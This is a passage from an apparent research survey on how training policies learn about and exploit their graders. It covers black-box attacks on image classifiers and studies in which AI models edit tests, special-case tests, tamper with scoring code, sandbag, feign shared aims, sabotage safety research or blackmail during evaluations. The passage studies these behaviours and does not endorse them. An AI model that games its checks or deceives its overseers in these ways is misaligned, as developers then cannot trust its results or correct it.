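Defenders reply that one person's experience is a poor guide, and that other heavy users find that models game everyday coding tasks fairly regularly. They also doubt that good design advice shows that a model has no beliefs about graders. Laboratories probably use language models with detailed rubrics to grade this kind of work too. When a request is realistic and the grader's criteria are hard to guess, a model that wanted a high score might do best by giving the user what he asked for.

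Neither side has measured how much of a policy's behaviour comes from habit and how much from beliefs about its grader, and the balance may differ between tasks. The same policy could answer a casual question about Vanuatu out of habit, without hedging, but think about how its answer will be marked when the question appears in a quiz with an answer key.

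## How much sampled scores reveal about a hidden scorer

A policy usually has to rely on scores to learn anything about its grader that it didn't learn in pretraining, and each score is only a number. It usually needs far fewer scores to find one way to exploit the grader's rule than to work out the whole rule.

### A scorer that adds up points

The easiest scorer to work out is a linear one. It measures d features of a response, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

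r(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

A linear reward model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, the d weights and a constant, and d + 1 well-chosen scores determine them. Suppose the features are the number of hedges, the length in hundreds of words and the number of bold phrases. A plain answer scores 1.0. The same answer scores 0.2 with a hedge, 1.3 with a hundred extra words and 1.1 with a bold phrase, so the weights are −0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. These four scores are enough to predict that the same answer with two hedges and two hundred extra words will score 1.0 − 1.6 + 0.6 = 0.

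An ordinary policy doesn't use this calculation to choose its responses. If its long answers always contain one more hedge than its short ones, no number of scores will separate the weight on length from the weight on hedging. The Bayesian policy in the last section couldn't separate the weights on length and tone for the same reason.

Noise increases the number of scores a learner needs. A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, but real responses differ in many ways that the learner isn't tracking, and those differences act as noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the learner has to estimate each of 100 weights to within about 0.1. If it changes one feature at a time, it needs about 400 scores per feature, or 40,000 in all. If it switches every feature on or off at random in each response and fits all the weights together, it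 needs only about 1,700, because each score carries information about all 100 weights. Sampling from a policy also varies many features at once, so it can be fairly efficient if the features vary independently.

Curvature limits how far the results apply, because scores near one response reveal only how a curved scorer behaves near that response. The handwritten reward in the first section stops rising once an answer contains six of its eleven expressions of certainty. A learner that starts from a plain answer can work out all eleven weights from twelve scores. But a learner that starts from an answer with seven of the expressions sees no change in the score when it adds or removes any one of them, and may conclude that none of them matters.

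### Perturb, score, average

When d is very large, a learner can change everything at once, at random, and look for the direction in which scores rise. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, showed that this works even with one score at a time. Their example is a company that divides its advertising budget among d channels and learns only its total profit each week. If f is the unknown profit function and x the current plan, the method is:

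1. Pick a random direction u of length 1 and try the plan x + δu, where δ is a small distance.
2. Observe the profit f(x + δu).
3. Use (d/δ) · f(x + δu) · u as an estimate of the slope of f, and average many such estimates.

Directions that lead to high profits get more weight, so the average points toward higher profit. With one channel and f(x) = 3x, a company at x = 1 that takes a step of δ = 0.1 earns 3.3 if it moves up and 2.7 if it moves down. The two estimates of the slope are 33 and −27. Their average is 3, the correct slope, but each estimate is far off because most of the profit doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the company also knows that it earns 3 at x = 1, it can subtract that from each profit before estimating the slope, and both estimates are then exactly 3.

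The average is the slope of a smoothed version of f, which replaces each value with the mean over a ball of radius δ around that point. A larger δ smooths away more of the function's detail, while a smaller δ makes individual estimates larger because the formula divides by δ. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Efficient Communication* (2026) builds on this method for learners who see only one value per round.

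Reinforcement learning from sampled scores is closely related to Flaxman and colleagues' estimator. If a policy's responses were points normally distributed around x, the score times ∇ log p would be that estimator, and subtracting a baseline would serve the same purpose as subtracting the profit at x.

Even with a baseline, estimating the slope takes many comparisons when there are many dimensions. A perfect comparison still measures the slope along only one direction. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and the true slope is 1/d on average, so the two are nearly perpendicular when d is large. After m comparisons, the cosine between the averaged estimate and the true slope is about √(m/(m + d)), which is 0.71 when m equals d, 0.30 when m is a tenth of d and 0.10 when m is a hundredth of d.

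Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out how much this slows a learner searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped (convex) function. The table leaves out constant factors, and ε is how close to the lowest value the learner wants to get.

| What the learner gets in each round | Rounds needed | With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
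| The full slope | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Two scores that share the same noise | d/ε² | 100,000 |
| One noisy score | At least d²/ε² | 100 million |

A learner gets far more than twice as much information from two scores with the same noise as from one, because subtracting them cancels the noise. Something similar happens when a training program compares several responses to one prompt, since the prompt's difficulty affects all their scores. For a linear scorer the advantage mostly disappears, and a learner that sees single noisy scores also needs only about d/ε² rounds.

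Duchi and colleagues proved that, with two scores per round, no method can improve on the second row by more than a constant factor in the worst case, when the learner has no idea which way the function slopes. A learner with some idea of the direction can do much better.

### Fooling image classifiers

Researchers have measured how much better attacks on image classifiers work when the attacker has the classifier's weights. The attacker changes a photograph slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. With the weights, an attacker can compute which change to each pixel value would most increase the classifier's error. A "black-box" attacker can only submit images and see the error on each.

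*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) treats black-box attacks as a bandit problem. Inception v3, a standard classifier, takes 268,203 numbers as input, so measuring its slope one number at a time would take 268,204 queries per image. But an attacker doesn't need the whole slope. In one test, the researchers moved every input number up or down by a small fixed amount, using the correct direction for a random 20% of the numbers and a random direction for the rest. About 60% of the directions were therefore right, and the classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images.

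They also proved that the best existing attack was close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the slope in advance. But real attackers know that the slopes at successive small steps of an attack are very similar, with a cosine of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so an attacker can estimate one value for a whole square of pixels. Squares ten pixels wide cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 100.

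The algorithm keeps a guess at the slope, with one value per square, and carries it over from step to step. In each round it nudges the guess in a random direction and its opposite, uses two queries to find out which version raises the classifier's error more, and moves the guess that way. Then it changes the image slightly along the new guess. The results below are for attacks that could change every number by a small amount, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

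| Attack | Average queries per success | Failures | Average queries on images that the older attack solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack, no prior | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Prior over time | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Priors over time and neighbouring pixels | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

The second row shows no reduction in average queries because the newer attack also solved harder images. On the images the older attack could solve, the newer one used about 30% fewer queries.

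Later attacks needed far fewer queries, mostly because they used better priors. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a change designed to fool one classifier often fools another, so an attacker can develop the change on a surrogate whose weights are available. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, combined a surrogate's gradient with queries to the target. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, used one classifier as a surrogate to fool another with a median of 6 queries, and succeeded on 99.9% of images. They took this as support for their assumption that the networks learn similar functions.

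*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an attack that needs only one or two queries per image, with a success rate above 99%. It searches only for the best way to blend several surrogates, so the search dimension d is the number of surrogates rather than the number of pixels. The attack also fooled Google's commercial image service on 91% of images, with 2.9 queries per image. These counts don't include the work of training the surrogates.

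Better search also reduced the number of queries needed. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changed square patches at random positions instead of estimating slopes, and needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than a recent competing attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks that use queries and 30 that rely on transfer between models.

### Is pretraining a surrogate?

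A policy trained on text about graders, or one that shares a base model with its reward model, also starts with a rough estimate of the slope. If that estimate is good, a few scores may be enough to confirm it, as with the image attacks.

But the two cases differ in several ways. An attacker computes the surrogate's slope from its weights and then tests it on the target. An ordinary policy has no separate model of its grader to differentiate, and its guess about the grader matters only if it changes what the policy writes. The surrogates are also much closer to their targets because both learned to label the same kind of images, whereas the correlations between language models' preferences and reward models' scores in *One Bias After Another* averaged only about 0.1.

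The attacker's task is also easier. Any wrong label counts as success, and the attacker can change thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to notice. A policy has to beat the score its ordinary good answers already get, and it can't change words by such small amounts.

A wrong guess about the scorer may also do more lasting damage to a policy than to an attacker. If an attacker's surrogate is misleading, its queries soon fail. LeBA, an attack mentioned in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, keeps updating its surrogate with the target's replies. But a policy that expects its grader to dislike blunt answers may give so few of them that it gets almost no scores that could correct the mistake.

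### Climbing a leaderboard without reading the data

An attacker can also gain without a prior. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised for machine-learning competitions like those on Kaggle. Contestants submit predicted labels for a set of examples, and a public leaderboard shows how accurate the labels are.

Suppose there are 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant who hasn't looked at the data does the following:

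1. Submit 1,000 lists of random labels.
2. Keep each list that scores above half, and reverse every label in each list that scores below half.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the 1,000 lists.

A random list is right about 50% of the labels, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Reversing the bad lists turns every deviation into a gain, which brings the average to 50.4%. For any one example, then, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The average is a quarter of a standard deviation above 500, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. With k lists and n labels, the accuracy is roughly

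Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best single list out of 1,000 would score only about 51.6%.

The contestant is again perturbing, scoring and averaging. The leaderboard is a linear scorer with 10,000 features, since each correct label adds 1/10,000 to the score, and each random list is a random direction. If the contestant weights each vote by how far the list's score is from one half, as Flaxman and colleagues' method would with a baseline, the accuracy rises to about 62%.

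The contestant could learn every label by submitting one list and then changing one label at a time, but that takes about 10,000 submissions. With a tenth as many, the attack guesses about 60% of the labels correctly. Each guess provides about 0.03 bits of information about a yes-or-no label, so the contestant has learned at most a few hundred of the 10,000 bits in the labels. Yet the resulting submission scores 20 standard deviations above chance. Ilyas and colleagues' attacker also needed only about 60% of the directions to be right.

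The gain disappears on examples the leaderboard doesn't cover, where the contestant is still right half the time. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* therefore recommends judging contestants only on examples for which they have never received a score.

A policy might exploit a fixed set of training problems by learning which answers happen to pass. But a bonus for a confident tone applies to every prompt, so scores on questions about Vanuatu and Peru both provide evidence of it. A policy that has learned to sound confident on those questions will probably also gain from doing so on questions it has never seen.

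### Bits per episode

Counting bits gives a limit that applies to any method of learning. If a fraction p of attempts pass a pass/fail grader, the result of one attempt carries at most

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit if half the attempts pass, 0.08 bits if 1% pass, and 0.0015 bits if one in 10,000 passes. In the last case, 10,000 attempts together carry about 15 bits, less than the information needed to specify one word out of a vocabulary of 50,000. However efficient the optimiser is, the scores can't tell it more about the grader than this.

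Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* made this argument about reinforcement learning of language models. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called its rank. In a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, the scores could provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on to the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, at rank 1, has 3 million parameters, so the researchers expected it to have room for everything the run could teach. In their experiments, it learned as well as full training did. On larger supervised datasets, where every token provides information, small add-ons fell behind.

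*TinyLoRA* went much further and reported 91% accuracy on school mathematics with 13 trainable parameters, though the model had already been instruction-trained. Lu's *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning* (2025) cites another version of the argument, Yingru Li's *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compared how much information models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides up to about 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens to get one bit. For tasks that take a million tokens, reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information for the same amount of computation.

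Many graders give more than a pass or a fail. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but according to the Oxford piece, a model probably could not extract more than a few useful ones. In Blum and Hardt's leaderboard example, the accuracy of a random list carries at most about 7.7 bits, and the contestant uses only one, whether the score is above or below half.

A more serious objection is that reinforcement learning works too well for a method that gets so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains within ten steps, while training a model to imitate its own successful answers does worse despite using information from every token. The essay's explanation is that most of the information in text is irrelevant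 to succeeding at the task, while the few bits from reinforcement learning are all about success. It accepts that these bits are few, and concludes that reinforcement learning works only when the model is already close to being able to do the task.

The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. If the reward model rewards confidence too much, the same few bits identify that bonus just as precisely. A policy that can already write without hedging needs few bits to learn the exploit.

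Scores don't help a policy if every attempt gets the same one. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on scores produced no learning on problems the model never solved. The researchers made progress by training a second model to write comments on each step, explaining what had gone wrong. They also note that very different mistakes get the same score when the feedback is a single number. A policy could therefore learn much more about a grader from its written comments than from its scores alone.

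### The whole scorer or one profitable direction

The full-knowledge view needs training to find the responses that the reward model scores too highly, which can take far fewer scores than learning the reward model. Suppose, for simplicity, that the eleven expressions of certainty in the handwritten reward are single words in a vocabulary of 50,000. Learning every word's score by testing one word at a time takes 50,001 scores. To find one rewarded word, a learner can submit half of the vocabulary, check whether the score is above zero, and keep halving whichever part contains a rewarded word. This takes 16 scores.

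Recovering a real reward model is harder, because it has billions of weights and scores words in context, but the number of weights overstates the difficulty. If developers trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs of responses, people's choices between them supplied at most 100,000 bits. Someone who knew the base model, the training procedure and all the pairs would lack only those bits, fewer than the 320,000 that Thinking Machines Lab's run could have provided. So counting bits alone doesn't rule out recovering a whole reward model. But a policy doesn't have the pairs, and it gets scores only for its own responses. Those scores reveal nothing about how the reward model would treat responses the policy never gives, as the comparison of two runs with the same random seed showed.

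A policy sees scores only for answers it samples, so the number of answers it needs to find a feature that raises its reward depends on how often its answers already contain that feature. Suppose the word "certainly" adds 1/11 of a point to an answer's score, and other differences between answers make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 20 answers containing the word are enough to distinguish the bonus from that variation. The policy needs about 400 answers in total if one in 20 contains the word, which is a small part of a training run, but about 200,000 if only one in 10,000 does.

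## Which exploits are found under which kind of access

A policy that sees only scores can learn an exploit only if something close to it already turns up in its samples. A model that can read the tests, or has read about earlier hacks, may start with exploits it would otherwise sample too rarely to learn. As access widens, exploits should therefore shift from shortcuts in the answer to interference with the scorer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 broadly fit this, but few of them vary access alone.

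### Scores and little else

Deng and colleagues trained language models on programming problems 325 times to learn when hacking takes over. They used two open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and collected more than 19 million programs. A program earned half a point for compiling and 3 more points for passing either the full tests or a weaker check, which was the loophole. In 305 of the runs, the policy could supply the weaker check itself. In the other 20, the weaker check covered only the examples printed with the problem.

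These policies saw slightly more than scores. For the first loophole, the prompt named the function that would evaluate the program but didn't show it. For the second, the prompt showed the example tests. The policy wasn't told that it could exploit either loophole. Both exploits were simple. The first used checks too weak to catch a wrong program, and the second used programs that returned memorised answers to the examples.

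Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs are hacks, or the last step if a run never reaches that level. Some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less often. For the same starting policy, onset also varied with the learning rate, the number of samples per problem and the order of the problems. It differed even between repeated runs with identical settings.

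The simulator described earlier is their attempt to predict the onset without running the training. For each problem, it expresses the policy's starting chances of writing a correct program and of writing a hack as log-odds against the chance of anything else, and training adds an offset Δ to each. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

new Δ = old Δ + η · (A · old Δ + b),

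where η is the learning rate. The simulator calculates A and b from the programs sampled at that step and its fitted estimates of how much the problems affect each other. The term b pushes the offset by the same amount however far it has already moved, while A speeds up or slows down a change already under way.

A made-up example shows why a hack's starting rate doesn't determine its onset. Suppose the policy writes a correct program 60% of the time, a hack 1% of the time and something else 39% of the time, and η is 1. If b adds 0.1 to the hack's offset at every step and nothing else changes, hacks make up half of the samples after 46 steps. If A is 0.05 and b is unchanged, this takes 25 steps. If A is zero but the offset for correct programs rises by 0.05 a step, it takes 83 steps, because the hack's offset then grows only 0.05 a step faster than theirs.

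Deng and colleagues tested the simulator by fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the first loophole. They then predicted the onset for eight training set-ups of the larger model and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five of the real runs to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. One set-up had an error of exactly zero in both comparisons, probably because its runs seldom reached the onset and so counted as ending at the last step. Without that set-up, the simulator's error is still lower, at 12.9% against 26.9%.

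They also designed a set of training-problem orderings by hand to delay hacking, then used the simulator to pick four with a late predicted onset. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these four than under four simpler orderings: random, hack-prone problems first, hack-prone problems last, and easy problems first. The policies also wrote slightly more correct programs before hacking began. Some of the simpler orderings are poor, so a developer who already uses a sensible order should expect a smaller gain.

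Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. Taking more samples per problem also made hacking start earlier. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for GRPO, in which going from 16 samples to 64 roughly doubles the average push towards a rare exploit.

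### The reward model's slope

Developers can train image and speech generators by differentiating through the reward model, a method called reward backpropagation. By 2024, researchers had tuned image generators with both this method and policy gradient. More recent work compares the two methods or examines problems with reward backpropagation.

An optimiser that follows the exact slope of a reward model's score can find flaws that sampling misses. Suppose the score for a 10,000-pixel image includes a tiny ripple for each pixel, 0.001 · sin(100x), where x is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, and these ripples are unrelated to the image's quality. The optimiser can move every pixel to the top of its nearest ripple by changing its brightness by at most about 0.03, which is hardly visible. If the ripples initially cancelled each other out, this adds 10 to the score.

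Suppose a policy samples images with random noise of about 0.05 in each pixel. The ripples nearly cancel in every sample, so their total varies by only about 0.07 from one image to the next. The policy gradient estimates the slope of the average score over these noisy images, much as Flaxman and colleagues' method estimates the slope of a smoothed function. This averaging shrinks each ripple's slope by a factor of more than 250,000. The slope from a real improvement, such as a sharper outline that scores better over a wide range of brightness, remains after averaging.

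*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) gives a similar explanation and tests the two methods on image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. The goal was for one generator to produce similar images in 8 steps instead of its usual 256, and for another to do so in 5 instead of 50. The reward was the similarity between the fast and slow versions' images, judged by either one image-recognition network or four together. The table gives the distance between generated and real images, measured by FID, a standard statistic for which lower is better.

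| Generator and reward | Before training | Reward backpropagation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, one network | 35.04 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 |
| 8 steps, four networks | 35.04 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 |
| 5 steps, one network | 31.45 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 |
| 5 steps, four networks | 31.45 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 |

Policy gradient did better in every row, although in the second row the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. In the third row, reward backpropagation left the images slightly further from real ones than they were before training. Reward backpropagation also gained about 2 points from the three extra networks, while policy gradient gained 0.2 and 1.1. One would expect this if reward backpropagation depended more on the flaws of a single scorer, since a ripple in one network's score is unlikely to match a ripple in another's.

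The comparison has limitations. The runs that used backpropagation generated images without random noise, and the researchers cut the backward calculation short to fit it into memory. Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out that the two methods would estimate the same slope on average if both used the same noisy images. So the noise may account for much of the smoothing, and a policy gradient with very little noise could also follow ripples. FID also measures image quality, which can suffer for reasons other than reward hacking.

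Policy gradient didn't prevent hacking either. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained past their planned length, the reward kept rising while the images developed artefacts. They chose the training length based on image quality, not the reward, and they warn that hacking comes sooner and is harder to spot with larger models and images.

Some exploits are available only to policy gradient. Tighkhorshid and colleagues also added a reward based on the size of the compressed image file. The size changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and reward backpropagation can't optimize it. Policy gradient still can, because it samples images and compares their rewards. A test suite that returns pass or fail has no slope either, so knowing the exact slope wouldn't help find exploits in most coding graders.

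*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech generator trained by reward backpropagation to sound more emotional. It learned to add audible mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model scored as emotion. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the speech from 1 to 5. A version trained only on labelled recordings got 3.52 for emotion and 3.72 for naturalness, and the version trained by reward backpropagation got 3.65 and 3.61. The margins of error for naturalness overlap, so the drop in naturalness is less certain than the clicks.

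Wang and colleagues didn't compare against a policy-gradient version, so we can't tell from their results whether sampling would have avoided the clicks. They did show that a better reward model helps. They retrained theirs with less confident labels, mixtures of recordings, and small distortions chosen to fool it. Reward backpropagation with the retrained model scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness, both higher than the recordings alone. Training against small distortions directly smooths the ripples in the reward model, leaving fewer for a policy to exploit through the exact gradient.

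The speech generator is a language model that produces sound as tokens. During training, the method replaces each token choice with a weighted blend of the options, which it can adjust by small amounts. Developers of text models mostly don't do this, but text being made of tokens doesn't rule it out.

### Tests and scoring code in view

On coding tasks, a model can sometimes read the grader. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what already trained models do with that access. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so a program could pass only by violating it. They then told the models to follow the specification. They used 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 shorter problems, with two kinds of contradiction for each.

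GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs when one expected value was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On the shorter problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating when the tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods, including writing code that recognised a test and handled it differently.

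Zhong and colleagues then varied the access on the software repairs:

- With full access, the models could read and change the tests, and all the rates above come from this condition.
- With read-only access, editing the tests no longer worked. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated that way, but other methods survived.
- With hidden tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

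With hidden tests, a near-zero cheating rate is weak evidence that a model isn't trying to cheat, because if it can't see a wrong expected value, it can pass the test only by guessing that value. The read-only condition is more informative because it removes one exploit without changing what the model knows about the tests.

More feedback also led to more cheating. When models could submit several times and learn which tests they had failed, the average cheating rate on the contradictory repairs rose from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Access determines which exploits are possible, but it is a poor predictor of how often a model will use them. On the shorter problems, instructions made a much bigger difference than feedback. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when a prompt gave loose guidance and 1% when it told the model to stop and report flawed tests.

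How often models use an exploit also depends on how hard it is to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted a file with the solution to a word-guessing game and made it harder to find in six stages, from an obvious place to an encrypted file in a crowded directory. Each of five models ran 30 times at each stage. On average, models hacked less at each successive stage, and two of them hacked every time at the easiest stage and never at any other. Because the game and the exploit stayed the same, this is one of the cleaner tests of how ease of access affects hacking, though it covers a single exploit in a simple game.

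METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the entire scoring function, it hacked more than 43 times as often (about 30% of runs or more). It hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. Some of its hacks targeted the scorer directly. In one, its program returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated and interfered with the measurement of the program's speed.

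METR suggests that seeing the scoring function made it easier for the model to bypass and may also have prompted it to try. It adds that the RE-Bench tasks are harder and that the model acts on them through different software. METR also searched for hacks more thoroughly on RE-Bench, where researchers inspected unusually high scores and then read every run of the affected tasks. On HCAST, they used a language model to flag suspicious runs for people to check, which may have missed more hacks. The 43-fold difference is therefore weak evidence for the effect of access alone.

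o3 also sometimes acted on access that it didn't have. In a coding-contest task, it often wrongly assumed that the answers were somewhere in its files, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, on the grounds that earlier training had probably instilled the behaviour. A model can apparently carry an exploit from an environment where it worked to one where it can't.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) took 456 agent runs that people had labelled, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and worked out which exploits each of six standard protections would have blocked, without running the agents again. Checking the work in a separate environment that the agent can't reach would remove most of the exposure caused by how a benchmark gives agents access to files and scores. None of the six protections helps when the check itself accepts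 work it should reject.

In one example, an agent copied answers it had found on the internet and got full marks because a separate checker graded only the final answer. Another agent did the same task honestly and got the same score. The reward model that scores a confident tone too highly has this kind of flaw, and hiding its files from the policy would not fix it.

### Hacks described in advance

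In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told models about exploits before they could discover them. They described the hacks to some models in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They trained others on synthetic documents about the hacks, much as Højmark and colleagues used documents to change beliefs about a grader. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in coding environments where the hacks worked.

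According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to hack and then began to misbehave in other ways, although the training rewarded only success on coding tasks. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged research on AI safety, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more widely, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, the most reliable was telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

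Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and a prompt that hinted at the available hacks. Correct programs couldn't pass, so honest solutions couldn't delay hacking as they had in some of Deng and colleagues' runs. The researchers then scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour. In one test, the model learned that a system able to detect its misbehaviour was about to arrive, and it could use blackmail to prevent this. Misbehaviour rose sharply as models began to hack, but not in models that never learned to.

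They then added about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. With these documents, the model learned to hack faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was hacking within 10 to 15 steps. But the documents contained both facts about the hacks and approval of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing an exploit from the effect of treating it as acceptable.

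The documents also made the later misbehaviour worse. Models that had read them ended with average misbehaviour scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had only the hints. Some of the increase appeared before reinforcement learning, since the documents alone made blackmail and similar behaviour more common in the monitoring test, but the difference between the groups remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They note that MacDiarmid and colleagues could avoid such early effects only with a particular set of documents in which 1% of the text was about hacking. Diluting the documents didn't help in Jose and Stastny's own experiments.

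Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave four open models the same information, using either a prompt or synthetic documents to describe three ways of interfering with a test program. They then trained the models with 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. A second checker, which none of the three methods could fool, measured how many programs returned the right answers. With the prompt, the pass rate on the ordinary tests rose while the rate on the second checker stayed close to zero. Prompts that described the hacks but forbade them delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

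With the documents, the models used different exploits. Gemma and Llama models mostly ended the tests early. The larger of two Qwen models mostly changed how the tests reported failures, and the smaller one adopted the early-exit method late and used it less. Both Qwen models also memorised answers to particular tests, which wasn't one of the three methods. So which exploits a model used depended on both the documents and what it already tended to write.

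Hu and colleagues also tested whether a finished model would pick up an exploit from another model's work. They gave it 3, 5 or 10 programs that a model that had learned to hack in training had written for other problems, all of which had passed the ordinary tests. When the examples came from the larger Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5% of its programs with 3 examples, 73.6% with 5 and 84.9% with 10. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% throughout.

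The kind of exploit mattered too. With examples from the Gemma model, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in only 15% to 19% of its programs, and more examples made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model's exploit looks like ordinary test set-up code that another programmer might reuse, while the early exit looks out of place. Other models did not hack noticeably when given examples from models that had read the documents without reinforcement learning, or from models that had reinforcement learning without the documents. In this set-up, producing an exploit that other models would copy apparently required both the documents and reinforcement learning.

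### The evidence by kind of access

The table lists the exploits that were typical of each kind of access, and what else changed in the comparisons.

| What the model or its optimiser has | Typical exploit | Evidence | What differs besides access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, with a hint of the check in the prompt | Memorised answers; weak checks of its own | Deng and colleagues, 325 training runs | No comparison with wider access |
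| The reward model's slope | Faint image artefacts; clicks in speech | Tighkhorshid and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Noise and a shortened backward calculation in the first; no policy-gradient version in the second |
| Visible tests | Edited tests; special treatment of tests | Zhong and colleagues, finished models | Little, but hidden tests make success almost impossible |
| The whole scoring function | Taking the scorer's answer; interfering with its measurements | METR, finished models | Task difficulty, surrounding software and the search for hacks |
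| Descriptions of hacks, then scores | Whichever known hack suits the model | Hu and colleagues; Jose and Stastny | In the second, documents that also approve of hacking |
| Other models' passing programs | A copy of the exploit in them | Hu and colleagues, finished models | Little when only the number of examples changes |

The rates behind the rows aren't comparable because they have different denominators. Deng and colleagues divide by all sampled programs, and METR divides by all runs. *Countdown-Code* divides by the programs that pass the visible tests, so that a model that fails everything doesn't look honest. If a model writes 100 programs, of which 10 pass by cheating, 10 pass honestly and 80 fail, its hack rate is 10% by Deng and colleagues' method and 50% by *Countdown-Code*'s.

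## Whether beliefs about the grader change what the policy does

The hack rates in the last section measure how often exploits occurred but don't show what caused them. To test whether a belief about the grader caused them, a researcher has to change only that belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Telling the policy about its grader

The simplest way to change a belief is to make a claim in the prompt. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried this in a side experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Before harmful requests, they added a paragraph in which the user introduces himself as John, a grader on the model's training run. John says he gives low scores to hedging and partial answers, and he asks the model not to report the conversation to OpenAI.

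At first, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests, with or without the paragraph. The researchers then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers when the paragraph was present and penalised them when it wasn't. Afterwards, the model answered 96% of the requests harmfully with the paragraph and under 1% without it. In its written reasoning, the model treated the grader's preference as its reason to answer before 94% of the harmful answers, and noted that the conversation might be a test before 22% of them.

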